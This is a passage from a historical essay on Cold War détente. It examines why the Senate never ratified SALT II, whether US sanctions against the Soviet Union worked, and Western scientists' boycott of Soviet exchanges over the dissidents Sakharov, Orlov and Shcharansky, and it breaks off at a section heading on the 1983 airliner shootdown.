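In the week of the talks, Soviet courts sentenced Ginzburg to eight years in a labour camp and Shcharansky to 13 years in prison and camp. Vance delivered a personal message from Carter about the trials during the talks, and he met at length with Shcharansky's wife before leaving. He and Gromyko also exchanged new proposals on the remaining obstacles to a treaty, including whether and how each side could modernize its missiles (NZPA-Reuter, *Vance and Gromyko move closer to new S.A.L.T. pact*).

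The SALT talks continued at that time despite the human-rights disputes, which suggests that such disputes alone could not stop them. Both governments had strong reasons to keep negotiating, and neither was asking the other to abandon terms they had already agreed on.

Dobrynin understood the American position well. In a political letter of 11 July 1978, *Soviet-American Relations in the Contemporary Era*, he wrote that Washington now treated détente as "partitioned," protecting nuclear arms talks while making most other cooperation depend on Soviet behaviour. He called this a half-hearted version of détente but advised his government to pursue SALT energetically. He also claimed that Soviet firmness over Shcharansky had forced the administration to retreat and say that the talks would continue.

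Dobrynin was writing to his own minister, Gromyko, about a policy that both had supported, so he may have exaggerated his satisfaction. But his reasoning shows that because Carter protected SALT, Soviet leaders could try Shcharansky without expecting to lose the agreement they most wanted. Still, cancelling the Geneva meeting might not have helped Shcharansky. The Politburo had refused Carter's request before it knew whether Vance would attend, and a court that has publicly called a man a traitor cannot easily release him because a foreign president objects.

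A private exchange achieved more for some of the prisoners. Time reported that by July 1978 American officials were considering trading two Soviet spies arrested in New Jersey for Shcharansky. In April 1979 they exchanged the two spies for five prisoners, including Ginzburg and Valentyn Moroz, a Ukrainian historian on the list Sakharov had sent Carter. Shcharansky stayed in prison until another exchange in 1986. Orlov's imprisonment led American scientists to protest.

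### From Geneva to Vienna

The negotiators needed almost another year. By autumn 1978, Carter was telling Gromyko that relations seemed to be improving rapidly. But in October Vance complained in Moscow that Soviet leaders had missed a chance to finish the treaty after American concessions on cruise missiles, according to a memoir passage in the Office of the Historian's *July–December 1978*.

A December meeting in Geneva also ended without agreement. Carter had just announced that he would open full diplomatic relations with China, and Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* considered whether that had caused the delay. Some arms questions were also unresolved. During missile tests over the Pacific in July, Soviet engineers had encoded the data transmitted from the warheads. American listening stations used that data to check what was being tested. Time's *Vance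 and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* described the dispute.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Brezhnev had not forgotten March 1977, and at their first full session he asked what would happen to arms limitation if one side began revising past decisions or acting as if they did not exist. By then, human rights were a small part of the conversation. The Press's *Carter-Brezhnev bid to use S.A.L.T. as spur to wider talks* (1979) reported that Carter affirmed the US commitment to human rights in a dinner toast but did not elaborate. It also reported that opposition in Congress was coming from members who thought the Soviet Union was helping left-wing movements take power abroad.

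### Why the Senate never voted

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. Several problems made the necessary 67 votes harder to find.

The doubts about verification concerned the treaty itself. The Soviet Union was encoding test data, and the United States had lost its listening posts in northern Iran after the revolution in early 1979. Some senators also thought the limits favoured the Soviet Union because it could keep its very large missiles. These senators might have opposed SALT II even if relations between the two countries had been good.

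At the end of August, Senator Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. Church supported SALT II but faced a difficult re-election, and he said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the troops remained. Vance said he would not be satisfied with the status quo. Officials then found that Soviet troops had probably been there since the early 1960s. Soviet leaders refused to move them, and on 1 October Carter accepted assurances about their role. The dispute delayed the treaty in the Senate by about a month and lost it some support.

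Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November. The crisis occupied Carter and added to the impression that the United States was weak. This helped senators who wanted higher military spending before any arms treaty, even though the Soviet Union had not taken the hostages and the treaty had no bearing on them.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 on 9 November, but on 20 December the Armed Services Committee adopted a critical report by 10 votes to none, with seven members abstaining. The narrow first vote and the critical report suggest that Carter did not have the 67 Senate votes he needed for the treaty even before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in force a few days later. He might have won them in 1980, but the presidential election would have made that harder.

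The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan removed the treaty's remaining chance of Senate approval. Carter warned Brezhnev that the invasion could be a "fundamental and long-lasting turning point," in a letter reproduced in Alpha History's *Carter protests Soviet invasion Afghanistan 1979*. On 3 January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the next day he announced trade and exchange penalties. The delay postponed a vote he would almost certainly have lost, though it looked like another penalty. He left the treaty with the Senate so that senators could return to it later.

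SALT II's troubles may also have made the invasion slightly more likely. On 4 December Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that Soviet leaders feared that relations would keep declining and put even arms control in doubt. He thought they had apparently decided that the advantages of more direct intervention in Afghanistan outweighed the disadvantages. If they already expected to lose the treaty, the prospect of losing it could not deter them. But Shulman was guessing at their reasoning, and he also cited the confusion in Tehran and the possibility of American military action there.

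Human rights hardly appear in this sequence. Carter's early campaign could have hurt ratification indirectly, by delaying the treaty until the Senate was less friendly. But the formal talks restarted within two months of the failure in March 1977, and most of the remaining delay came from disputes over missiles and perhaps from the opening to China.

Spillover explains why SALT II was never ratified far better than deliberate linkage does. Carter and Vance spent nearly three years trying to protect the treaty, and Brezhnev tried to finish it, but neither side could control how senators reacted to events in Ethiopia, Cuba, Tehran and Afghanistan. Soviet leaders did choose to intervene in Ethiopia and Afghanistan, so they partly caused the spillover. Some senators already opposed the treaty's terms and used these events to strengthen their case.

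Both sides largely kept to SALT II's main numerical limits until November 1986, although the Senate never approved the treaty and it would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. Carter said that the United States would respect the limits if the Soviet Union did, and Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, adopted much the same policy. In 1985 he ordered a missile submarine dismantled to stay within one of the limits. His administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking some provisions, including the one on encoding test data. In November 1986 the United States exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

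Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, argues that arms control outlasted détente because it aimed only to make the rivalry safer, not to end it. The observance of SALT II supports this, since each government still wanted to restrain the other's missile force when they agreed on little else. The two governments could maintain existing restraints without Senate approval, but Soviet leaders would not make new reductions under an unratified treaty. They never removed the roughly 250 launchers and bombers needed to reach the treaty's lower ceiling of 2,250.

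## Did suspending cooperation work as a punishment?

Unlike SALT II's limits, much US–Soviet cooperation did not outlast détente. Between 1976 and 1982, Ford, Carter and Reagan each punished Soviet conduct by stopping unrelated trade, technology sales or official exchanges.

### Four suspensions

| Offence | What Washington stopped | How long | What Soviet leaders did | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
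| Intervention in Angola, 1975–76 | Meetings of joint commissions on housing, energy and commerce | Postponed in March 1976 | Kept supporting the MPLA | Probably little cost to either side |
| Trials of dissidents, July 1978 | A computer sale; unlicensed exports of oil technology | Sale cancelled; licensing continued under Reagan | Kept Shcharansky in prison until 1986 | Mainly American suppliers |
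| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Grain sales above 8 million tonnes a year, phosphates, much advanced technology, many official exchanges | Grain and phosphates until April 1981; agriculture agreement until 1985 | Kept troops there until 1989 | American farmers, manufacturers and taxpayers; Soviet buyers, who had to find substitutes |
| Martial law in Poland, December 1981 | Aeroflot flights, high-technology licences, oil and gas equipment, three science agreements | Oil and gas sanctions until November 1982; no new space agreement until 1987 | Kept supporting the Polish government | American and West European manufacturers, scientists in both countries, Soviet industry |

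Ford's penalty for Angola, the postponement of three meetings, was the mildest. A State Department spokesman said that actions like the Soviet Union's "have their penalties," according to The Press' *Blow to detente* (1976). But the MPLA had largely won by then, and the postponements were minor compared with a victory. Kissinger was also telling senators that more economic and technical cooperation would give both sides a growing stake in good relations, which was an argument for holding the meetings.

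Carter's response to the trials of July 1978 was also limited. He cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to TASS and required licences for exports of oil technology, according to Time's *Is trade a good weapon?*. Senator Jackson also wanted him to block a $144 million drill-bit factory that Dresser Industries had contracted to sell, but JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reported an understanding that the sale would go ahead. According to a later paper in the Reagan Library, the only concrete effect of the oil-equipment controls was to shift Soviet business from American to West European suppliers.

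After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter withheld 17 million of the 25 million tonnes of grain the United States had agreed to sell in the year to September 1980. Argentina refused to join the embargo, and the Soviet Union obtained much more grain elsewhere than Washington had forecast, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Carter maintained that he had still left Soviet buyers 10 to 11 million tonnes short. The US Agriculture Department expected the lost exports to reduce farm income by $3 billion in 1980, and early official estimates put the cost of extra price supports at $2 billion to $3 billion. Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, ended it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. In 1982 he offered to sell 23 million tonnes with a guarantee against another embargo, but the Soviet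 government declined.

Manufacturers had a similar experience. Carter's officials blocked Ingersoll-Rand from filling an $8 million order for a truck-engine assembly line at the Kama River plant, because Kama trucks were appearing in Afghanistan. The company told senators that the Soviet Union had ordered replacement equipment from a division of Fiat. Ingersoll-Rand recovered part of its loss through insurance, but insurers would not cover its proposed sales to the Soviet Union and East Germany, worth $60 million. It abandoned those deals, and several hundred workers and contractors lost their jobs.

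In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law to suppress Solidarity, an independent trade union. Reagan held Soviet leaders responsible and announced seven measures against them (Reagan Library, 1981). The most disputed one restricted oil and gas equipment, which the Soviet Union needed for a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended it to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. In *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions*, Reagan (1982) said the aim was reconciliation in Poland and acknowledged that little had changed there. Britain and France told their companies to fulfil their contracts anyway. Reagan lifted the oil and gas sanctions that November after his allies made a concession by agreeing to study East–West trade together, though Soviet leaders had made none.

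There is a better case that the sanctions on Poland itself worked. They restricted new credit and blocked membership of the International Monetary Fund, and the Polish government could hope to obtain both by easing repression. *President Reagan lifts trading sanctions* (Scally) reported that Reagan ended the sanctions in February 1987, after Poland had lifted martial law and freed thousands of political prisoners. Solidarity and church leaders had also asked him to end them. The Polish government may have had other reasons for its concessions, but they matched what Washington had asked for.

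### What happened to scientific exchange

Summits between 1972 and 1974 had produced eleven agreements on scientific and technical cooperation. State Department papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file show how far this cooperation fell. Carter's government cut funding after the invasion of Afghanistan. In the first half of 1980, exchanges under the space agreement were at about 30% of their level a year earlier. Reagan then let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology expire between May and July 1982. By about the start of 1984, activity under the remaining agreements was less than 20% of the 1979 level.

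The decline was uneven. In 1982, American participation in atomic energy exchanges was 75% of its 1979 level. It was 54% for health and artificial-heart research, 45% for the environment, 21% for agriculture and 5% for ocean studies, and energy exchanges had stopped. Officials had deliberately continued work that they thought particularly useful to the United States, especially in health, safety and environmental protection. When they partly reopened agricultural exchanges in 1982, for instance, they sent one team to collect Soviet forage plants and another to inspect the grain crop. No Soviet team came in return that year.

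Sanctions probably did not cause the whole decline. Exchanges between the two countries' academies of sciences, which ran under a separate agreement, fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) attributes this to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. The foundation also paid for some of the government exchanges, so the same cuts may explain part of the decline in the official figures. The US National Academy of Sciences separately suspended its joint workshops over Sakharov's exile.

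American researchers lost some valuable work. In 1982, 13 of them joined a Soviet ship for an ocean research cruise that saved the US oceanographic agency about $1.25 million. The following year the ocean agreement produced only a few routine visits. State Department officials judged that the space agreement had clearly benefited America more than the Soviet Union. Under the science and technology agreement, which Reagan allowed to expire, one American in a joint project on polymer concretes had used what he learned to win a contract for building MX missile bases.

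Reagan's policy was to keep the remaining agreements in force so that exchanges could expand if relations improved. But he also barred high-level contacts, and the environmental agreement had no American co-chairman. Officials warned that existing projects would finish over the next three years with nothing to replace them. They said they were keeping the structure of five agreements while "watching them atrophy."

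The two governments began to revive the agreements in 1985. That June they restored the one on agriculture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Revive Farm Accord Frozen Over Afghanistan*. At the Geneva summit in November, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, they also revived the general exchange agreement, which had lapsed after the invasion. A new space agreement followed in April 1987. Visits recovered more slowly in at least one programme. The National Research Council records that when the academies restored their full cooperation in 1985, funding still covered only 50 person-months in each direction. Washington ended these penalties without obtaining the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan that it wanted.

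### Signals, voters and the next invasion

Presidents can suspend cooperation for reasons other than getting the target to meet their declared demands. In *Economic Sanctions* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 27 cases and argued that critics judge sanctions too narrowly by those demands. A government may also want to show resolve, satisfy its own public or deter the next offence. GAO found sanctions better at achieving these modest aims. This is plausible, but success is also easier to claim when the aim is modest. Any penalty shows some disapproval, and a target that does nothing further may have held back for another reason.

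Reagan described the Polish measures as a signal. When asked on the day he announced them what he expected them to achieve, he said they were meant to convey "how strongly we feel" (Reagan Library, 1981). Signals are more believable when they also hurt the sender. By that measure, Carter's grain embargo, which hurt American farmers in an election year, was a stronger signal than Ford's three postponed meetings. Reagan lifted the embargo after 15 months, which showed how hard such a sacrifice was to sustain.

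The pipeline sanctions were costly too, but their message was confused. OTA listed five justifications that people had given for them:

- protesting martial law
- preventing West European dependence on Soviet gas
- holding back the Soviet economy
- opposing the use of forced labour on the pipeline
- denying the Soviet government foreign currency

A Soviet official could not tell from this list what Moscow had to do differently to end the sanctions, but he could see that they had divided NATO.

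The record on domestic opinion is also mixed. The National Security Archive quotes Garthoff's judgement that Ford's White House decided to "shelve" détente until after the difficult 1976 election. Postponing a few meetings let Ford look firmer while Kissinger continued to seek a SALT agreement. In 1978 Carter blocked the computer sale, as Jackson wanted, but apparently not the drill-bit factory, so he met only part of the demand for punishment. A penalty that pleases voters at first can also lose their support once it costs them money. Carter's grain embargo turned farmers against him, and in 1980 the Senate voted to stop funding its enforcement, although the House did not agree.

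Deterrence is harder to judge. The penalties over Angola did not stop Soviet leaders from intervening in Ethiopia the following year, and those over the trials did not stop them from invading Afghanistan. Carter said in 1980 that he wanted to discourage further Soviet moves towards Iran, Pakistan and the oil of the Persian Gulf. No such attack followed, but GAO noted that it is hard to know whether Soviet leaders had intended one. Their difficulty controlling Afghanistan also gave them a reason not to start another war.

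Poland offers better evidence. Western governments had threatened sanctions if Soviet forces invaded to suppress Solidarity, and GAO cites an analyst who thought the threat might have led Soviet leaders to rely on the Polish government instead. Minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, three days before martial law began, support that view. Andropov argued against sending troops even if Solidarity took power, partly because Western countries had already agreed on economic and political sanctions that would be a heavy burden. The war in Afghanistan and the risk of Polish resistance were further reasons for caution. If the threat did contribute, it mainly changed the means Soviet leaders chose, since they still wanted Solidarity suppressed.

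A government also needs to have some cooperation left to suspend. When a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, scientific exchange had already fallen to about a fifth of its 1979 level, so Reagan had less to take away.

### How often do sanctions succeed?

The best-known general estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who reported a rate of 34% across 115 cases since 1914 in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They gave each case two scores, each from 1 to 4, for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession could qualify even if sanctions were not the decisive cause.

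Robert Pape argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that only 5 of the 40 successes counted by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott were valid, which would put the success rate across all their cases below 5%. In his view, force had settled 18 of the others, the target had never made the concession in 8, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to an outcome even when a government also uses force. Much of the gap between the two success rates comes from this disagreement, because Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force and the other three were asking whether they help.

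Neither figure gives the odds for a particular Soviet case. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covered 204 cases and again found an overall success rate of 34%, but the rate varied with the goal. It was 51% when governments sought modest policy changes and 21% when they tried to disrupt military adventures, the category closest to the sanctions over Afghanistan. GAO also found that sanctions work better against friendly countries, which have ties to protect, than against adversaries. These studies mainly concern trade, finance and aid, so they are more relevant to restrictions on grain and pipeline equipment than to joint research on heart disease.

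Counting only imposed sanctions misses threats that work, because a target that gives in early may never be penalized. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1983 that nobody had convincingly shown Soviet leaders moderating a policy in response to trade sanctions or the threat of them. Its analysts did not have the Politburo minutes on the exit tax, which show Brezhnev making a small concession while he could still hope to avoid the penalty. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet leaders were already under sanctions, and meeting Carter's terms for lifting them would have meant abandoning the war.

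## Should scientists have boycotted Soviet exchanges?

While governments were cutting official exchanges, thousands of Western scientists were deciding for themselves whether to keep working with Soviet colleagues. Many pledged not to until the Soviet government freed the physicists Andrei Sakharov and Yuri Orlov and the computer scientist Anatoly Shcharansky. They were practising punitive suspension as private citizens, and their own research suffered somewhat.

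Physicists had kept up their contacts through earlier crises. In May 1960 a summit in Paris collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, yet an American delegation toured Soviet physics laboratories that month. According to an account in Physics Today, an American magazine for physicists, Soviet officials lectured the visitors on the American government's treachery, but individual scientists were as friendly as before.

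### Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky

Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he and Igor Tamm had pioneered the use of magnetic fields to contain a fusion reaction. In a 1968 essay he argued that intellectual freedom was essential to human society, and in 1975 he won the Nobel Peace Prize. In *The social responsibility of scientists*, an open letter from 1981, he argued that a government accountable to its citizens would not make a mistake like invading Afghanistan. He therefore thought free speech in the Soviet Union mattered to other countries' security.

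Orlov, an accelerator physicist, advocated holding the Soviet government to its promises in the Helsinki Final Act. Shcharansky also spoke for the refuseniks, people the authorities would not let emigrate.

American scientists had tried to protect Sakharov long before his exile. In September 1973, after 40 members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed a statement censuring him, Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, cabled the Soviet Academy to warn that "harassment or detention" of Sakharov would severely affect relations between the two countries' scientists. The cable appears in *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), the record of a U.S. congressional hearing. Handler said at the hearing that there was reason to believe the warning had given Sakharov some small protection. He thought Sakharov's standing as a physicist had also protected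 him.

Carter's officials had already deferred high-level exchanges because of the invasion of Afghanistan when the Soviet authorities sent Sakharov to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, on 22 January 1980. Soviet leaders therefore had less scientific cooperation to lose, which may have made the decision easier. But Sakharov had just criticised the invasion in public, and they might have silenced him even if it had meant losing more cooperation.

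### Cancelled visits and pledges

The organised refusals began when Orlov was sentenced on 18 May 1978. American physicists were due to leave two days later for a joint symposium on condensed-matter theory in Moscow. Physics Today reported that the group's leaders polled the 19 members who had not yet travelled. According to the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, the members voted unanimously to cancel. Harvard physicist Nicolaas Bloembergen also cancelled a lecture tour of more than three weeks.

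That summer a group of physicists in Berkeley, California, founded the organisation that became Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky (SOS). Morris Pripstein chaired it. Andrew Sessler, a co-founder and former director of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, described its work in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* (Sessler 1995). The founders first brought Shcharansky's wife, Avital, to the United States to meet scientists, paying with their own credit cards. More than 5,000 people came to a rally on the Berkeley campus.

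In 1979 Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky announced that more than 2,400 American scientists, including 13 Nobel laureates, had pledged to restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union. Most promised to withhold all personal cooperation until Orlov and Shcharansky were free, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Others would continue existing exchange programmes but oppose expanding them, stay away from international conferences in the Soviet Union and campaign against sales of advanced technology. After Sakharov's exile the group added his name to its own and recruited scientists abroad. Sessler counted 7,900 signers in 44 countries, while the guide to the Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records* puts the total above 8,000.

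The organisers called this a moratorium, not a boycott. In his thesis *Science et droits de l'homme*, the historian Charles Rhéaume (1999) explains that a moratorium let members break off official relations but keep personal contacts, through which they could press their case. Each scientist chose whether to sign, and the pledge would end once the prisoners were free.

The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, offered a narrower pledge. Its *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980) gives the pledge's terms and reports a poll of 1,280 members of the National Academy. Within about eight days 260 had replied, and 75% of them chose the pledge, which is about 195 people, or 15% of everyone polled. Members who felt strongly were probably the quickest to answer, so these early replies may not represent the rest.

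The National Academy also acted as an institution when its council suspended joint seminars and new projects for six months in February 1980. The council kept extending the suspension until 1985. The first meeting affected was a conference on laser beams and matter, according to the news report *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*. The penalty was mild, since the two academies had held only 23 workshops from the 1960s to 1981. Individual visits continued. In December 1980, for instance, two researchers from Moscow's Institute of Chemical Physics met Harvard and MIT faculty under the academies' exchange programme, as The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported. When an American scientist about to visit the Soviet Union asked Handler what he would do, Handler said he would not go.

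| Action | What participants stopped | What they allowed | When it was to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS pledge, 1979–80 | Visits to the Soviet Union and hosting of Soviet scientists | Personal contacts; for milder signers, existing exchanges | When the named prisoners were free |
| Federation pledge, 1980 | Official bilateral exchange | Personal contacts, sharing of papers, talks on war and peace | When Sakharov left exile |
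| National Academy's suspension, 1980 | Joint seminars, workshops and new projects | Individual visits, arms-control talks | After six months, but extended to 1985 |

### The case for refusing

Supporters of a boycott thought exchanges gave the Soviet government things it badly wanted. Valentin Turchin, who had headed Amnesty International's Moscow section before he emigrated, told Congress in January 1980 that Soviet leaders feared the free movement of people and ideas but wanted trade and prestige. In his view, the "doves" in Moscow were those who believed the West could hit back, so Western conciliation discredited them and helped the "hawks." He suggested suspending all contacts for perhaps a year and then reviewing Soviet behaviour, provided that scientists and the public supported the suspension and the government did not merely impose it.

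Sessler also believed Soviet science could not stay first-rate without foreign cooperation. Rhéaume quotes an anonymous department director at a major Soviet institute, who told a French colleague that cooperation was a "real need" and that a firm and lasting boycott was necessary. Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy, denied that Soviet science depended on cooperation, saying it had managed alone during the Civil War and, to some extent, during the Second World War.

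Soviet officials took the campaign seriously enough to answer it. According to the Hoover Institution's guide, the Communist Party's Secretariat, whose members included Gorbachev, commissioned an article in *Pravda* denouncing the first pledges. The article shows that the pledges annoyed Soviet officials, but it doesn't show that they would free anyone to end the pledges. Caution did not prevail in Moscow after 1980, although Turchin's argument suggests that it would have. However, the boycott was too incomplete to test his argument properly.

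Scientists were less willing to join the boycott when they had more to lose from it. Rhéaume found that Franco-Soviet cooperation almost stopped in biology but barely changed in space research. The Soviet Union was a leader in space, so French scientists were continuing some of the work that brought it the most prestige.

The argument from loyalty did not depend on whether a boycott would work. The Federation's founders had built nuclear weapons and later worried about them, and its leaders saw Sakharov as having followed the same path. "If scientists do not protect his voice, whose would they protect?" they asked. Many signers also felt they could not exchange toasts with Soviet officials while the Soviet government held their colleagues. This is a good reason for an individual to stay home, but a national academy also has to consider whom it could help by staying in touch.

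### The case for keeping contact

Opponents of a boycott said that visitors could meet dissidents and bring them scientific news and some protection. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*, two American groups were sponsoring a conference for April 1980 in the Moscow home of Viktor Brailovsky, a refusenik. Any protection this gave Brailovsky did not last. In his 1981 letter, Sakharov listed him among the scientists the authorities had deprived of their freedom.

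Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, told Congress it was naive to think that scientists' contacts could change Politburo decisions about Afghanistan or Sakharov. But he believed that private complaints had helped some individuals, and that American pressure had led Soviet authorities to begin sending younger, active researchers, including Jewish ones, where they had once sent mostly officials. A complete boycott would have ended those visits. However, Press was defending the administration's policy of keeping some exchanges, and he did not name the people he thought had been helped.

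A boycott would also hurt Soviet scientists who had no part in Sakharov's exile. Kip Thorne, a physicist at Caltech, continued a ten-year collaboration on gravitational waves with Vladimir Braginsky of Moscow State University. Thorne argued that contact between individual scientists mattered most when other channels were breaking down. But Soviet scientists could travel only with official approval, so an American host might be welcoming a brave colleague or a man who had denounced Sakharov.

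Georges Charpak, a physicist at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, proposed a selective boycott. He would attend conferences in the Soviet Union and protest from the platform, but refuse to work with known Communist Party activists. If Soviet authorities barred an invited speaker from travelling and sent a substitute, the organisers would turn the substitute away and use the speaking slot to discuss human rights. This approach would spare many innocent people from the boycott, though foreigners could easily misjudge who had cooperated with the authorities and who had merely kept quiet.

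Some evidence suggests that the risk of being shunned influenced Soviet scientists. Before a meeting of the Soviet Academy on 4 March 1980, Sakharov's supporters feared that its members would expel him. The Federation reported that some senior academicians planned to stay away, in case Western colleagues ostracised them for an expulsion. Expulsion needed a two-thirds vote, and Sakharov kept his membership and its stipend. The report is second-hand, and some academicians surely opposed expulsion on principle. But the protesters were threatening people who could do what they asked on membership, since academicians had a vote on that, though not on Sakharov's exile.

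Handler preferred to protest in person. Turchin and others urged him to boycott a February 1980 scientific forum in Hamburg for the 35 countries that had signed the Helsinki Final Act. Handler answered that staying away would spare Soviet delegates a public examination of their government's conduct. He led the American delegation, and national delegates at the forum sent Brezhnev a telegram urging Sakharov's return. Soviet leaders ignored both the telegram and the ongoing boycott of exchanges.

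### What Sakharov asked for

Sakharov supported the boycott. He and the mathematician Naum Meiman sent SOS a smuggled letter praising its first pledges. In 1981 Sakharov wrote that measures such as interrupting scientific contacts were "permissible and, in many cases, necessary". He also asked scientists to persuade Western officials to raise cases face to face, because he thought Soviet leaders never saw most letters of appeal.

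Sakharov made an exception for disarmament. In 1975, while attending a friend's trial in Vilnius, he said it was "absolutely unacceptable" to make respect for human rights a precondition for disarmament negotiations. In 1982 he told the Pugwash conference, where scientists from both blocs discussed weapons, that peace and disarmament had absolute priority over other problems. But he did not want anyone to keep quiet for the sake of arms talks, and he thought the fear that criticism would damage the talks was groundless.

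Sakharov had also backed Jackson's condition on trade, so he accepted linkage when the likely loss was commerce or research but rejected it when the likely loss was an agreement that might help prevent nuclear war. The Federation's pledge followed nearly the same rule.

### The Academy's arms-control dialogue

The National Academy applied this rule too. In September 1979, before the exile, Handler and Aleksandrov had tentatively agreed to set up a working group on arms control. The Academy exempted this project from its suspension, and in May 1980 it created the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). The committee had 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech.

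Soviet leaders controlled their side of the dialogue closely. A file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) shows that on 16 December 1980 five Central Committee secretaries voted to approve preliminary talks and told the Soviet Academy to submit its delegation and instructions for confirmation. To support its request, the Soviet Academy had also reported that Thomas Malone, the American Academy's foreign secretary, believed such talks could help restore the meetings that the Americans had broken off.

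Specialists from both academies held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982. They met in private. Yevgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet fusion programme and became chairman of the Soviet group, recalled in a 1997 interview with Russian Peace and Democracy that they usually met twice a year. In early 1983 he discussed a possible ban on antisatellite weapons with American members, including Richard Garwin of IBM. Garwin had signed the Federation's pledge to boycott official exchanges, but the pledge exempted talks on war and peace.

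The National Academies now describe CISAC as having provided communication "when no other channel existed." That overstates its role, because the two governments were negotiating over missiles in Europe from late 1981. CISAC was more distinctive in that it let specialists explore ideas without committing their governments, and it continued when the official talks stopped. Its durability is easier to establish than its influence. The National Research Council counts 30 meetings by 2004 and cites the two governments' interest in the participants' conclusions, but does not credit the dialogue with a particular treaty.

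The exemption also had a drawback, because it let Soviet leaders punish Sakharov without losing the scientific dialogue, just as they had been able to try Shcharansky without losing SALT. Sakharov was still in Gorky in April 1986, when Soviet scientists came to Washington for three days of talks with some of America's most prominent physicists (National Academy of Sciences, 1986). Still, ending the dialogue would have meant using the method that Sakharov had ruled out.

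### The releases of 1986

The National Academy ended its wider suspension before any of the three men was free. By 1985 its council had concluded that too little contact remained with the Soviet Academy to hope for help for imprisoned scientists, and after considerable debate it restored a broad programme. The Soviet Academy gradually began to answer questions about individuals, but said it would intervene only for its own former employees, who were less than a tenth of the people on American lists. By then, neither breaking contact nor resuming it had achieved much.

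Shcharansky left prison in a prisoner exchange early in 1986. Orlov left Siberian exile that October, under a deal that also freed Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist, and Gennadi Zakharov, an accused Soviet spy. The 1979 spy exchange had likewise freed Ginzburg and Moroz, whom the scientists' pledge did not name. The scientists' campaign may have helped keep Orlov and Shcharansky on the American government's list, but Soviet leaders released them in return for prisoners, which the scientists could not offer.

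Sakharov's release is not explained by such a trade. He wrote to Gorbachev on 22 October 1986 asking for an end to his exile. He promised not to speak on public issues except when he could not remain silent, and said he wanted to work on international cooperation in fusion. The Politburo had argued about his case in August 1985, and on 1 December 1986 it agreed to let him return. Gorbachev telephoned him two weeks later.

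In *Andrei Sakharov's Historic Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev* (Glezin 2025), the journalist Eduard Glezin collected participants' conflicting explanations for Sakharov's release from exile. Gorbachev said he could not move the country towards democracy while such a man was in exile. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev said Western pressure had delayed the release, because Soviet leaders reacted more sharply the harder anyone pushed them. Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, credited Western scientists and politicians, and at least three Politburo members who wanted a better international reputation.

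The timing supports Yakovlev and Gorbachev's main point, that the release was their own idea, though they had an obvious reason to present it that way. Nearly seven years of protest had not ended the exile, and a new leadership ended it within two years of taking office. Even Sessler said at the time that "the Soviets are moving to solve some of these problems themselves," according to The Scientist's *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists*. Rhéaume concluded that scientists' protests had played a crucial role, but he relied heavily on interviews with their organisers.

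Bonner's explanation fits the evidence best. Earlier Soviet leaders saw little to gain from freeing Sakharov. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and Western scientists and politicians had made it clear that they would take Sakharov's freedom as proof of change. The boycott may have contributed to that message, but so did Sakharov's Nobel Prize, years of press coverage and appeals by Western governments, and nobody has been able to separate the boycott's effect from theirs.

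## Why did arms talks survive the 1983 airliner shootdown but not the missile deployments?

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Reagan kept the arms talks going anyway, much as scientists who boycotted Soviet exchanges had made an exception for talks on war and peace. Within a week of the shootdown, American negotiators were back in Geneva to discuss intermediate-range missiles. Less than three months later, new American missiles were arriving in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out in protest, ending the talks.

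### The shootdown

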